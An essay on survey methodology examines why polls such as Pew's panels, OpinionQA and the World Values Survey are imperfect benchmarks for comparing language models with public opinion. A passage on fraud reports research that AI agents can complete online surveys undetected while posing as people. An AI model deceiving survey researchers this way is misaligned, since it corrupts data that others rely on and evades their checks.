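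A high response rate doesn't guarantee a representative sample either. The 2020 American National Election Study got answers from 36.7% of the people it selected. According to Enns and Marshall, *Why Are Surveys Struggling to Estimate Vote Shares* (Tyler, Hillygus and colleagues, 2026) found that Trump supporters were less likely to respond to the survey, and less likely to finish it if they did. Chapala and colleagues used this survey as the human standard for their simulated Americans. A model that produced more Trump supporters than the survey found might have matched the electorate more closely.

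Pew Research Center acknowledges in *Why have polls underestimated Donald Trump?* (2025) that the people most likely to answer a poll are also the most likely to vote Democratic for president. Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's vice president of methods and innovation, said in Pew's *Q&A* of May 2026 that some probability polls in recent elections were far off because of poor weighting. She called random selection the best possible start but said it was not enough.

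Pew now weights its panel to the official 2024 result, which should help with opinions that follow party lines. The correction works fully only if the Trump voters who answer resemble those who don't. The panel's figure for the 2024 vote can also no longer be used to check the panel's accuracy, because the weighting makes it match the official result.

*All polls are models now* (2026) places most polls on a spectrum between careful sampling and statistical modelling. Some opt-in pollsters start with an unrepresentative sample and use official figures and past votes to match it to the population. An address-recruited panel with a 3% response rate starts from a better sample but also relies on adjustment. If a researcher uses either kind of poll as a target, the weighted percentage depends partly on assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

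### Why accuracy on facts may not extend to opinions

An average error of 2.6 points on facts is reassuring, but it doesn't establish the error on opinions. In Meng's formula, ρ is specific to each question. The panels had almost no error on marital status and a large error on turnout, although the same people answered both questions. The error on an opinion question could be small or large, depending on how strongly the opinion correlates with willingness to take surveys.

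Many of the benchmark facts also depend heavily on age, education and income. A sample with the right mix of ages will have roughly the right share of married people. Views on immigration, privacy or trust in strangers vary widely among people of the same age and education, so matching a sample on those traits helps less with opinions. Unlike facts such as marital status, the opinions people report can also change with a question's wording, for example when it says "forbid" instead of "not allow".

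Two errors in a sample can also cancel out on a factual question, such as how people voted, but not on a question of opinion. Andrew Mercer tested an opt-in sample in a Pew study conducted just after the 2024 election (*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, 2026). The raw sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% each, within 2 points of each candidate's actual share. The honest respondents included too many Harris supporters, but people who gave careless or false answers disproportionately claimed to have voted for Trump. Removing suspected bogus respondents gave Harris a lead of between 3 and 7 points, so the raw sample would have looked better than the cleaned ones if judged by the election result alone.

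The choice of sample may matter less for estimates of the whole country's opinion than these examples suggest. Kennedy says that opt-in and probability polls can give similar results on questions such as approval of the president among all adults. She sees the danger in estimates for young adults and for rare views. In December 2023 The Economist and YouGov published an opt-in poll that found a striking amount of Holocaust denial among Americans aged 18 to 29. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* recounts that Pew asked a probability sample a few months later and found a different pattern. Official records don't show how many people hold such a belief, so the case for Pew's figure rests on how Pew found its respondents and how accurate its polls have been on facts that can be checked.

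### Chance error in small groups

Some of the 60 groups that OpinionQA compares models with have few respondents. In Wave 198, the margin of error for adults born in 2001 or later is 7.5 points, which corresponds to an effective sample of about 170.

Chance error also biases such a comparison against smaller groups. If a model matched the true opinions of young adults exactly, it would still miss the reported share on an evenly divided yes-or-no question by about 3 points on average, because the reported share varies by chance. Its OpinionQA score would average 0.97, while an equally exact match for the whole sample would score above 0.99. The model would seem to match young adults less well only because Pew had interviewed fewer of them. Averaging over many questions wouldn't remove the gap, because misses in either direction lower the score.

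The effect largely disappears for a model that is far from the truth, because chance moves the reported share towards the model on some questions and away from it on others. It mainly lowers the scores of models that are nearly right, and it matters more as scores rise above 90%, as some did in the study by Kambhatla and colleagues. A researcher can check for it by randomly splitting a group's respondents in half and scoring one half against the other, which shows roughly how well anything could score against a sample of that size.

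Researchers can also recalculate results on many random redraws of the respondents. Wu and Xiao did this 5,000 times and reported the resulting ranges. These ranges reflect chance variation in which survey-takers were sampled, but not any difference between people who take surveys and people who don't.

### Respondents who make up their answers

Some people, whom researchers call bogus respondents, sign up for opt-in surveys under false identities and click through as fast as they can to collect the reward. Mercer asked 11,114 people in an opt-in sample from November 2024 about things almost nobody could truthfully claim. About 10% said they had been to the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network Pew had invented. In all, 18% said yes to at least one of four such questions.

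Bogus respondents tend to say yes whatever the question, which most distorts estimates of rare views. If 2% of honest respondents hold some belief and 7% of the sample agrees with everything, the survey will record 0.93 × 2% + 7%, or about 9%. On an evenly divided question, the same people would add only 3.5 points. Many of them also claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because pollsters look for such people. Comparing a model's answers with those of young adults in an opt-in sample therefore means comparing them partly with the answers of people who may not be young.

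Respondents who fail trap questions affect the results of ordinary opinion questions too. Mercer asked whether undocumented immigrants should be allowed to stay in the country legally. When "should not be allowed" came first in the list, 43% chose it, but only 34% did when it came second. Removing everyone who failed the trap questions cut this difference from 9 points to 4. Removing those flagged by a commercial screening service, nearly half the sample, cut it to 5.

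Matching people to voter records, as some campaign pollsters do, raised the difference to 14 points. Matching requires people to give their name and address, and those who refused were more reliable than those who agreed. Only 3% of those who refused said yes to at least ten of fifteen ordinary yes-or-no questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed.

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that an AI agent could complete online surveys and almost always escape detection. His finding does not establish how often this happens. Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) accepts Westwood's result but adds that such agents answer substantive questions differently from people.

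The evidence so far suggests that AI-generated responses are uncommon on the better platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study that looked for automated text in about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and flagged fewer than 1%. The study also flagged about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth company, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but their quality was so poor that the researchers suspected old-fashioned scripts. Prolific, which sells access to opt-in respondents, paid for the study and supplied the detector, which Westwood points out outsiders can't check. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, so the figures may be too low for opt-in samples in general.

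In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. They also object that Westwood withheld his code. The journal rejected their reply, and two of the five have worked for or advised Prolific. Their distinction is still useful, and it separates automated accounts from real people who ask a chatbot for help. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of Prolific participants admitted using AI to write or choose answers, and 73% reported no use at all. People have a reason to understate their use, so 6% is better read as a minimum.

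In the experiments in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), AI agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people. That helps prevent accidental contamination of survey data, but a fraudster can look for an agent that will complete the surveys without disclosing that it is AI.

Address-recruited panels have a protection that doesn't depend on detection, because nobody can open an account without a letter from the pollster. Kennedy calculates that someone with five automated accounts could make $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys but only about $22 from Pew's panel. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, says in *Using nonprobability survey samples can be dangerous gamble* that it has met half the members of its panel in person. Pew and NORC both have an interest in the comparison, but the argument about incentives seems sound. It rules out large-scale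 fraud, but not a genuine member who pastes the questions into a chatbot. Enns and Marshall note that nobody seems to have measured how common that is on probability panels.

For most users of polls, automated answers are one more source of error. For researchers who compare models with people, they create a circular test. Suppose a fraction c of a sample's answers come from a model whose answers follow the distribution M, and the rest follow the public's true distribution T. The reported distribution is

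R = (1 − c) × T + c × M

so the gap between M and R is (1 − c) times the gap between M and T. If 1% of the answers are automated, the model's apparent error shrinks by 1%, which hardly matters. At 16% it would shrink by about a sixth, and the model would seem to have moved closer to the public because part of the public was the model. OpinionQA is safe from this, since its last wave dates from July 2021, before chatbots were widely available. Newer targets from opt-in samples need a check.

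## Whether World Values Survey answers are comparable across countries

Weighting can make each national sample resemble its own population, but comparing countries also requires that people who hold the same opinion give the same answer wherever they live. LCSR (2015), a Russian laboratory for comparative social research, gives the example of two people in different countries who both disagree with a statement about gender equality but give different answers. One may care more about equality, but they may also have read different translations, or one may have spoken to an interviewer while the other filled in a form. People in one country may also tend to choose stronger answers or feel more pressure to give respectable ones.

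Any study that ranks countries by how closely a model matches them has to assume that these other explanations don't matter much.

### How the survey is run

National teams translate the World Values Survey's English master questionnaire into every language spoken as a first language by at least 15% of their country's population. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, counted more than 50 translations in the seventh wave. Teams reuse the old translation when a question has appeared before. This protects comparisons over time but also preserves any flaw in that translation.

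In many countries, a second translator checks the questionnaire by translating it back into English. This catches plain mistakes, but it is less likely to catch a phrase that has the right dictionary meaning and the wrong tone. Pew's experiments with "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" show that tone can matter a lot even within a single language.

Teams may also leave out a limited number of questions, usually because the subject is too sensitive or the concept makes little sense locally. The country would often differ most from others on these questions. A model's average match with that country is then calculated from the remaining, less divisive questions.

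Each team draws its own sample. For one country in the sixth wave, World Values Survey's *WV6 Results By Country* (2018) describes a design in several stages. The team drew clusters such as city blocks at random, chose 20 households in each, and interviewed the person in the household with the most recent birthday. It then used weights to correct the remaining differences from the population. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so 20 interviews on one block tell a pollster less than 20 scattered ones. With m interviews per cluster and a correlation r between neighbours' answers, the number of interviews needed grows by a factor of

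1 + (m − 1) × r

If r is 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and a team would need about 2,340 interviews to reach the effective sample of 1,200 that the survey now asks of most countries.

Different organizations conduct the fieldwork in different places. World Values Survey Association's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset* (2021) lists Ipsos for Ecuador, the Egyptian Research and Training Center for Egypt, and a separate contractor for the north of Cyprus. Most countries in the seventh wave used face-to-face interviews, but Canadians answered online and New Zealanders by post. In Pew's experiment, moving from telephone to web lowered the share who were very satisfied with their family life by 18 points. A gap of that size between Canada and a country that used interviewers could come largely from the survey mode.

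### One attitude and several ways of using a scale

Measurement invariance is the property that a set of questions measures the same thing, on the same scale, in different groups. The usual way to define it is to write each answer as a function of an attitude that nobody observes directly:

answer = τ + λ × η + chance error

Here η is the person's attitude. The loading λ is how many points the answer rises when the attitude rises by one. The intercept τ is the answer of someone whose attitude is zero. Suppose people in three countries answer a question on a scale from 1 to 10, and their attitudes run from 0 to 10.

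| Country | How people answer | Average answer if the average attitude is 5 | Average answer if it is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 0.8η | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| B | 2 + 0.8η | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| C | 3 + 0.4η | 5.0 | 5.8 |

If the average attitude is 5 in every country, country B will wrongly appear one point more favourable than country A. Countries A and C will correctly appear identical, but if attitudes in both then rise by two points, the measured change will be twice as large in A as in C.

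Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance. Configural invariance requires that the same questions belong together in every country. Metric invariance also requires the same loadings. Countries A and B meet that condition, so a researcher could fairly compare how strongly the attitude is related to age in each. Comparing their averages requires scalar invariance, which also requires the same intercepts, which A and B don't have.

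To test whether answers are comparable, researchers take several questions on one subject and fit a statistical model in which each country has its own loadings and intercepts. They then refit the model with these held equal across countries and see how much worse it fits. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, describes a common rule that accepts this equality, called invariance, if a standard index of fit falls by no more than 0.01 and a measure of misfit rises by no more than 0.015.

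The test can miss exactly the problem in the table. Suppose an attitude has three questions, all with a loading of 0.8, and people in country B add a point to each. Since

2 + 0.8η = 1 + 0.8 × (η + 1.25)

their answers look just like those of people who use the scale as country A does and whose attitude is 1.25 points higher. The test will pass and credit country B with a stronger attitude. It can find different intercepts only if the extra points vary from one question to another.

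Bratt looked for a real case of this kind in the European Social Survey, which normally uses face-to-face interviews. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in its tenth round let people fill in the questionnaire themselves. People probably report less trust in others and in politicians when there is no interviewer to impress, so answers from these countries were not equivalent to answers from the rest. Bratt checked whether an invariance test would detect the difference, and concluded that passing the test does not guarantee that answers are comparable.

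### The dispute over the survey's value indices

Ronald Inglehart, who led the World Values Survey for many years, and the political scientist Christian Welzel combined its questions into indices of how values differ between societies. One, the index of emancipative values, is meant to measure how strongly people claim authority over their own lives and grant it to others. It uses 12 questions: three on the qualities people want in children ("autonomy"), three on the acceptability of divorce, abortion and homosexuality ("choice"), three on the position of women in education, jobs and politics ("equality"), and three on the priority of free speech and of having a say in government and at work ("voice").

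José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested this index and several related ones in 2016, using all the survey's data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that the values were mostly not comparable across countries, except among a few Western post-industrial societies. Rudnev (2016) recalls in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* that he and a colleague had tried something similar earlier, but their models produced no solution because the countries differed too much.

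Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, criticizes Alemán and Woods for using only 11 of the 12 questions and two of the four groups, and for covering only four of the ten cultural zones into which Welzel divides the world, three of them with a single country each. Sokolov repeated the test on all ten zones with data from the sixth wave. In every zone, at least one question had a loading that was very weak, negative or indistinguishable from zero, so the index failed even the configural level. Only the "choice" group passed, and its three questions also met the stricter levels across all the countries in the survey when Sokolov used a newer method that tolerates small differences between countries.

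Welzel and Inglehart (2016), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, replied that invariance tests are the wrong standard for their index. The tests assume that one underlying attitude produces all the answers, so the answers should rise and fall together. Welzel and Inglehart regard their index as a sum of parts that need not be correlated. Bratt gives the example of a survey that adds up how much beer, wine and spirits people drink. The total is meaningful even if beer drinkers avoid wine. Welzel and Inglehart also argued that they are measuring societies, not personalities, and that random errors in individual answers cancel out in a country's average. Their main evidence is that these averages correlate strongly with national outcomes such as democracy.

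Averaging many answers reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove the error in the table, which is systematic. If everyone in country B adds a point to their answer, the country's average also rises by a point.

The index's correlation with democracy is better evidence, because a meaningless number would not predict anything, but the index could predict democracy for the wrong reasons. All three questions about women ask how far people agree with claims that put men first. Acquiescence, which is more common among people with less schooling, could therefore make poorer countries seem less egalitarian than they are. Since poorer countries also tend to be less democratic, this error would strengthen the correlation. Sokolov similarly argues that measurement error accounts for part of the strong correlations between countries' averages, and that the index mixes several kinds of values, each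 related to democracy differently.

In a second reply, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, argued that failed tests are often a product of arithmetic. A scale has ends, and when a country's answers crowd against one of them, there is little variation left for a correlation to pick up. Suppose half a country's people accept divorce and half accept homosexuality. The correlation between the two answers can be as high as 1. Suppose that in another country half accept divorce but only 5% accept homosexuality. Even if every one of the 5% also accepts divorce, the correlation can't exceed

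√((0.05 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.23

A test may report that the two questions don't belong together in the second country, although people there understand them perfectly well.

This is a good argument against taking every failed test as a sign that people misunderstood the questions, but it does not show that they understood them in the same way. It is also weaker against Sokolov's results than against some others, because he used a method designed for ordered answers. That method estimates the relation between the underlying attitudes and so avoids much of the ceiling effect.

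In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2023), Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues rejected several of these arguments as conceptually and statistically wrong, and argued that values lie behind the answers and are not just their sum. According to Bratt, both they and a group led by Ronald Fischer used examples to show that an index can predict what theory says it should and still be biased. Fischer's group was more conciliatory and called invariance tests crucial but not the only tool. Welzel and two colleagues replied to both groups in *Against the Mainstream* (2023), where they still claimed that failed tests are an artefact of different averages on scales with fixed ends.

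Bratt tested how much the dispute matters in practice. He used three questions about trust in other people and three about trust in political institutions, asked of 546,954 respondents in 39 countries over 11 rounds of the European Social Survey. For each country he computed a simple average of the answers and a score from a statistical model that allows for differences in loadings and intercepts. Within a round, the two correlated at 0.99 or higher for trust in people and at 0.98 or higher for political trust. Even a single question gave correlations of about 0.96 or more. But the confidence intervals around the simple averages were too narrow, which made the countries look more distinct than they were.

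These results support comparing average trust across European countries. They are weaker evidence that answers are comparable in the World Values Survey, which covers far more varied countries with less uniform methods, or on indices that combine questions about child-rearing and abortion. They also cannot rule out an answering habit that affects every question equally, because it would be present in both the simple averages and the adjusted scores, which come from the same answers.

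### Using a story as a fixed point

In 2004, Gary King and colleagues proposed a way to detect such habits. Respondents rate themselves and then use the same scale to rate imaginary people, whom the interviewer describes in short "anchoring vignettes". If people in country B add a point to everything, they will add it to the vignettes too. Someone in country A might rate themselves 5 and the person in a vignette 4, while someone in country B gives 6 and 5, so both place themselves one point above the same person.

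King's group asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexico had recently voted out its ruling party and China had no competitive national elections. Respondents also rated how much say people had in short vignettes, one of which described a man who lacks clean drinking water, can't vote and suffers in silence. More than 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When the researchers compared people's self-ratings with their vignette ratings, the Mexicans ranked above the Chinese.

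The correction assumes that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for others, and that everyone understands the story as describing the same situation. The second assumption is hard to guarantee across cultures, since a man without clean water may seem unlucky in one place and ordinary in another. Vignettes also lengthen the interview considerably. Liu and colleagues selected 144 opinion questions from the seventh wave, and five vignettes for each would add 720 questions. Without the vignettes, researchers cannot apply the correction to the published data.

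### Answers under repressive governments

Vignettes can't correct for people deliberately misreporting their views. In a country that punishes dissent, respondents are safer saying they support the government, particularly when a stranger interviews them at home.

A list experiment lets people reveal a view without stating it. A random half of the sample sees, say, three harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. The other half sees the same three plus the sensitive one. The estimate is

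share who hold the sensitive view = average count with it − average count without it

so averages of 1.9 and 1.1 would imply that 80% hold it, while no individual has said so.

In early 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments to estimate support for Vladimir Putin in Russia at about 80%. This was within 10 points of what direct questions implied, and they concluded that his popularity was largely real. Studies in China found larger gaps. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg reported in 2019 that four common measures of support for the regime were 24.5 to 26.5 points lower in list experiments than in direct questions. Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues later found that more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but list experiments put support between 50% and 70%.

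List experiments have their own errors. They are imprecise because the harmless statements add random variation. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each half has 500 people, the margin of error is about 12 points, compared with about 3 for a direct question to all 1,000. People may also miscount or pay less attention to a longer list, which lowers the estimate whatever the fourth statement is. Frye's group had this problem when they repeated their work between 2020 and 2022. The new lists put Putin's support 10 to 20 points below the polls, but placebo lists, on matters people had no reason to hide, also gave estimates that were too low. The group judged that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested.

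An error of the same kind may explain part of the Chinese gap, but it would have to be larger than the one suspected in Russia to explain all of it. Some people in China almost certainly edit their answers to such questions. How much they conceal is uncertain and must vary by subject. People have less reason to hide from the state their views on how children should behave than their level of confidence in the government, though they may still hide unpopular views from an interviewer.

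### What is in the gap between a model and a country

Put together, a country's average answer to a question has four parts, leaving aside errors in the sample:

recorded answer = opinion + translation + scale use + concealment

The last three can be positive or negative. Suppose a country's average recorded confidence in its government is 7.5 out of 10, of which habits of scale use account for 0.5 and caution for 1. Actual confidence would be 6. A model that answers 5 would be 2.5 points from the recorded average but only 1 point from actual confidence. A model that answers 7.5 would get a perfect score against the survey, partly for reproducing people's caution.

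Liu and colleagues compared eight models, including GPT-5, with the survey's seventh wave in 66 countries. They asked the models to write out percentages and used OpinionQA's score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 against the United States and 0.895 against Chile, but only 0.786 against Egypt and 0.788 against Myanmar. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model had seen much more English and Spanish text. That is plausible, but other factors could contribute, such as differences in how people use the answer scale. On a question with ten answers, a one-step shift in scale use changes the score by up to 1/9, or 0.11, the same as the gap between the United States and Egypt. Scale use is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a shift would bring some of a country's answers closer to the model's and move others away.

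Durmus and colleagues found that machine-translating the questions did not bring a model closer to speakers of the language. Liu and colleagues used the survey's own translations and saw an improvement in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. Switching from English to Chinese raised the models' average similarity score for China from 0.812 to 0.837, and switching to German raised the score for Germany from 0.841 to 0.861. The official translations may not explain the different findings, because the two studies also used different models and obtained the percentages differently. Still, some of the distance from China in an English test is due to the language of the test.

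How much comparability matters depends on the purpose. A forecast of what share of Egyptians chose each printed answer has to account for how translation, scale use and respondents' caution affect answers. It therefore doesn't need measurement invariance, and a single question is enough. A claim that the model's opinions are closer to Americans' than to Egyptians' requires the question to work the same way in both countries.

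An index has to meet a stricter standard, because each of its questions has to work the same way everywhere and the questions also have to combine in the same way. When researchers put a model on the same index, as some do by placing it on a cultural map of the world, this has to hold for the model too. If 12 questions don't form a coherent index in every cultural zone, there is little reason to assume that they do for a model.

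*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) explains why the distance between a language model's score and a country's published score can't be determined with another survey of values, by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. Hofstede scored countries on dimensions such as individualism, and researchers can compute new scores with his questionnaire. But each formula includes a constant the researcher is free to choose, and nobody has published the constants behind the reference scores. The manual also warns that scores are comparable only between samples matched on everything except nationality.

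They worked around this by asking Jev, the system that Wu and Xiao had also used, to answer as matched Saudi and American characters and taking the difference, so that the constants cancelled out. In the expected direction, the difference covered 87% of the published gap between the two countries in English and 62% in Arabic. But it also departed from the published gap in other directions, and on one dimension, long-term orientation, it was the wrong way round. Taking the difference also did not remove the effect of translation. In English, the Saudi characters agreed more strongly than the Americans that nobody should ever break an organisation's rules, but in Arabic the two answered alike.

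### Countries and social groups in Europe

An August 2026 study by Wightman and colleagues avoided some of these problems by staying within one region and one carefully standardized survey. They used the eleventh round of the European Social Survey, from 2023 and 2024, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek 47 questions on values and opinions, 20 times each and only in English, and took each model's most frequent answer to each question. Respondents scored higher the closer their answers were to the model's. This method compares each person with one fixed answer, so it doesn't measure distributional alignment, but it allowed them to study country and social group together.

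On average, the models were closest to people in Sweden and furthest from people in Bulgaria, with a difference of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gap for any single social trait was 0.05, between Protestants on one side and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians on the other. Respondents with more education and income were also closer to the models. Wightman and colleagues then reweighted each country to have the same mix of social traits as the whole sample, and the differences between countries hardly shrank. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in scores, depending on the model. Country and 15 social traits together explained between 28% and 43%.

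The researchers checked whether differences in how groups use the scale could explain the main pattern by scoring an imaginary model that always picks the middle. This model has no opinions, so it can match one group better than another only if that group gives less extreme answers. Groups did differ in this way, but not enough to explain the main pattern. The overall scores are more doubtful, because a model that answers in the middle is never very far from anyone's answer. The study describes Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, the two models with the highest scores, as tending to answer in the middle.

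Country mattered much less for most of the models on 21 of the questions, which form a short version of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each of these questions describes a person, for example someone who thinks it important to be rich, and respondents rate how much that person is like them. The other questions cover topics such as gay rights, climate change and trust in the European Parliament, on which national politics and news may have more influence. A researcher measuring how a model differs from various countries could find a large or a small difference depending on which set of questions they chose.

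Wightman and colleagues also cite studies which found that Schwartz's questions are more comparable across countries than the World Values Survey's indices and reach metric invariance in Europe. They conclude from this work and Alemán and Woods's that the concepts are stable enough across the countries they compare. That seems too generous. Alemán and Woods found comparability only among a few Western post-industrial societies, while the sample includes Ukraine, Serbia and Montenegro. The evidence for Schwartz's questions does not extend to the other 26 questions. Metric invariance also only supports comparing how values relate to other things, such as age or voting. Comparing the answers themselves, as the scores do, would require equal intercepts as well. Schwartz recommends subtracting each person's average rating from all their ratings before comparing values, to correct for a habit of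 giving high or low numbers. Scoring both people and models this way would show how much of the distance between Sweden and Bulgaria on Schwartz's 21 questions comes from that habit.

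## Old survey waves and answers that change on repetition

A country's percentages can change from one survey to the next because people have changed their minds, or because some have died and others have come of age. Someone asked the same question two weeks later may also pick a different option even though their opinion hasn't changed. Only new fieldwork can show how much a country's percentages have changed since an old survey. Inconsistent answers affect even a survey that has just finished, and they can bias its percentages in a direction we can work out.

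### How old the targets are

Thirteen of the 15 waves in OpinionQA took place between April 2017 and September 2019, according to the dates that Santurkar and colleagues list. The other two are from February and July 2021. Nearly nine in ten questions were therefore asked before the pandemic, during Donald Trump's first presidency, and the median question dates from January 2019.

Respondents who were 18 to 29 in the oldest wave are now about 27 to 39, so scoring a model against that wave's "young adults" on questions about guns compares it with answers from people who are now mostly in their thirties. Roughly one in seven of today's American adults were children at the time.

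Most countries took part in the World Values Survey's seventh wave only once, and at different times. GESIS lists fieldwork in the United States and Russia in 2017, in Ukraine in the summer of 2020 and in India in 2023. A comparison of Russians with Ukrainians therefore uses answers from late 2017 and mid-2020, both before Russia's full-scale invasion. In Myanmar, one of the countries that models matched worst in the study by Liu and colleagues, the interviews took place about a year before the military coup of February 2021.

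The eighth wave won't replace these data soon. *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, from the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, now gives the end of 2028 as its completion date, two years later than planned. For Europe, the European Values Study's *Cooperation agreement* (2023) provides for joint fieldwork with the World Values Survey in 2026, and its *Survey 2026* reports that the first country started in December 2025. South Africa's interviews took place between October and December 2024, so its answers will be about four years old by the time the last countries finish.

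### Questions that belong to a particular moment

The GlobalOpinionQA question about the economic problems of Greece and Italy is undated, but its wording suggests about 2012, when investors doubted that either government could repay its debts. The model Durmus and colleagues tested in 2023 called these problems a minor threat. That may have been a fair judgement for 2023, but the score measures how closely it matches the answers people gave during the crisis.

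Questions about presidents go out of date even faster. In July 2021, when Pew conducted the last of OpinionQA's waves, 55% of Americans approved of the way Joe Biden was doing his job. By September, after the withdrawal from Afghanistan and a new surge of coronavirus, Pew found that only 44% did. A model that matched the July figure would have been off by 11 points within about two months. Biden left office in January 2025, so the question no longer applies.

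Pollsters also change their questions as events unfold, so an old question may have no current figure. Pew Research Center (2017) asked people in 38 countries about possible threats to their country, and the militant group ISIS and climate change were among the top answers. Pew Research Center's *Despite Pandemic, Many Europeans Still See Climate Change as Greatest Threat* (2020) covered 14 countries in the first months of the pandemic. A median of 69% called infectious disease a major threat, and 70% said the same of climate change. The 2020 list included terrorism in general but not ISIS.

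Many questions in these datasets depend on when they were asked but don't name a president or crisis, so a user couldn't find them by searching for those names. One OpinionQA question is whether "the country's current economic conditions" are helping or hurting white people, where "current" means September 2019. A GlobalOpinionQA question is about relations "these days" between Muslims and people in Western countries.

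In other cases, the subject of the question has changed since the survey. In May 2017, Pew asked how people would feel about computer programs making hiring decisions. This was more than five years before ChatGPT was released, and respondents probably pictured something quite different from what the same words would suggest today.

Telling the model the date of the survey only partly solves the problem, because the comparison then tests forecasting and does not show whether the model's answers match what people think now.

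### What happens when pollsters repeat a question

To find out how much a target's age matters, researchers need questions that pollsters have repeated in the same or nearly the same words. In the table, opinion changed quickly on one such question, barely moved on another, and changed and then changed back on the third. The figures on artificial intelligence come from Pew and the others from Gallup.

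| Answer | 2021 | Later reading | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% | 52% (2023) | 50% |
| In favour of the death penalty for murder | 54% | 53% (2023) | 52% |
| Immigration should decrease | 31% | 55% (2024) | 30% |

Suppose a developer had trained a model to match all three shares from 2021 exactly. By 2025, it would be 13 points too low on concern about AI, 2 points too high on the death penalty and 1 point too high on immigration. The change on AI is well beyond chance, but the change on the death penalty is too small to distinguish from chance. Gallup's polls have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin for the difference between two of them is √(4² + 4²), or nearly 6.

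The age of a target is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy. On immigration, the 2021 figure was 24 points off after three years but almost right after four. A researcher who checked only the 2025 poll would conclude that opinion on immigration is very stable. On AI, nearly all the change came between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Discounting old data by a fixed amount per year would have discounted the death penalty data too much and the AI data too little.

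An old target can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the answers on AI are grouped into "more concerned" and everything else. A model that gives "more concerned" a probability of 50% scores 0.87 against the 2021 poll and 1 against the 2025 poll, while a model that gives it 37% scores 1 against the 2021 poll and 0.87 against the 2025 poll. Newer models are trained on more recent text, so a benchmark from 2021 may penalize them for reflecting more recent opinion.

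On some subjects, opinion moves the same way almost everywhere, so the errors from relying on old surveys don't cancel in an average. According to Pew Research Center's *Global economic conditions as a threat* (2025), the share of people who see the world economy as a major threat to their country has risen in 21 countries since 2017. Across the 25 countries surveyed in 2025, concern was highest in Greece (85%) and lowest in India (49%), with a median of 70%. A model that matched the 2017 answers would understate concern in most of these countries.

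### Models compared with three waves

Liu and colleagues tested whether models are closer to recent opinion than to older opinion. They compared answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with the fifth, sixth and seventh waves of the World Values Survey, which began in 2005, 2010 and 2017, using the 75 opinion questions that appear in all three. Both models were closest to the seventh wave, and their scores also varied least in that wave. Liu and colleagues suggest that the people who rated answers during the models' training held recent views, and that the growth of social media has left more text from recent years.

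Both explanations are plausible, but the choice of countries may account for part of the result. Liu and colleagues kept only countries that the models already matched well, meaning that the model's score was within 0.02 of the score of the average human distribution across countries. They seem to have used the seventh wave to choose them. Most countries fell short of that standard, so the ones they kept include some where the model's match with the seventh wave was unusually good by chance. That luck would not carry over to the earlier waves, so their scores would be lower even if the models did not lean towards recent opinion. Choosing countries with half of the questions and comparing waves with the other half would remove the problem.

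The comparison also can't show that the models reflect opinion today. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, several years after most of the seventh-wave interviews. A model can be closer to that wave than to the two before it and still not match current opinion. It may lag behind changes in public opinion since the interviews, or it may have moved away from the wave in a direction the public didn't.

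### How random error changes a percentage

Now suppose that opinions don't change. Of 1,000 people, 800 agree with a statement and 200 disagree, but everyone has a 15% chance of giving the wrong answer because they misread the question, click carelessly or interpret a vague word differently that day. Then 680 of the 800 who agree will say so, and 30 of the 200 who disagree will also say they agree. The survey will show 71% agreement, although the true figure is 80%.

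In general, if a share p truly agrees and a share e of answers flip at random, the survey reports

p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

On the right-hand side, the distance between the true share and 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so the result moves towards 50%. Here the distance shrinks from 30 points to 21. Each person is equally likely to slip, but more people hold the majority view, so it loses more answers than it gains. An even split stays even because the slips cancel out. Interviewing more people doesn't correct the shift towards 50%, since a survey of a million would also report 71%.

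A model that agreed 80% of the time would score 0.91 against this survey, while one that agreed 71% of the time would score 1. Random error also shrinks differences between groups. If 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans truly agree, the survey will show 71% and 36%, so the gap falls from 50 points to 35. A model that reproduced the real gap would seem to exaggerate how divided the parties are.

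Groups that make errors at different rates can also seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose 80% of each of two groups agrees with a statement, but people in the first group mistakenly give the opposite answer 5% of the time and people in the second 20% of the time. The survey will show 77% agreement in the first group and 68% in the second.

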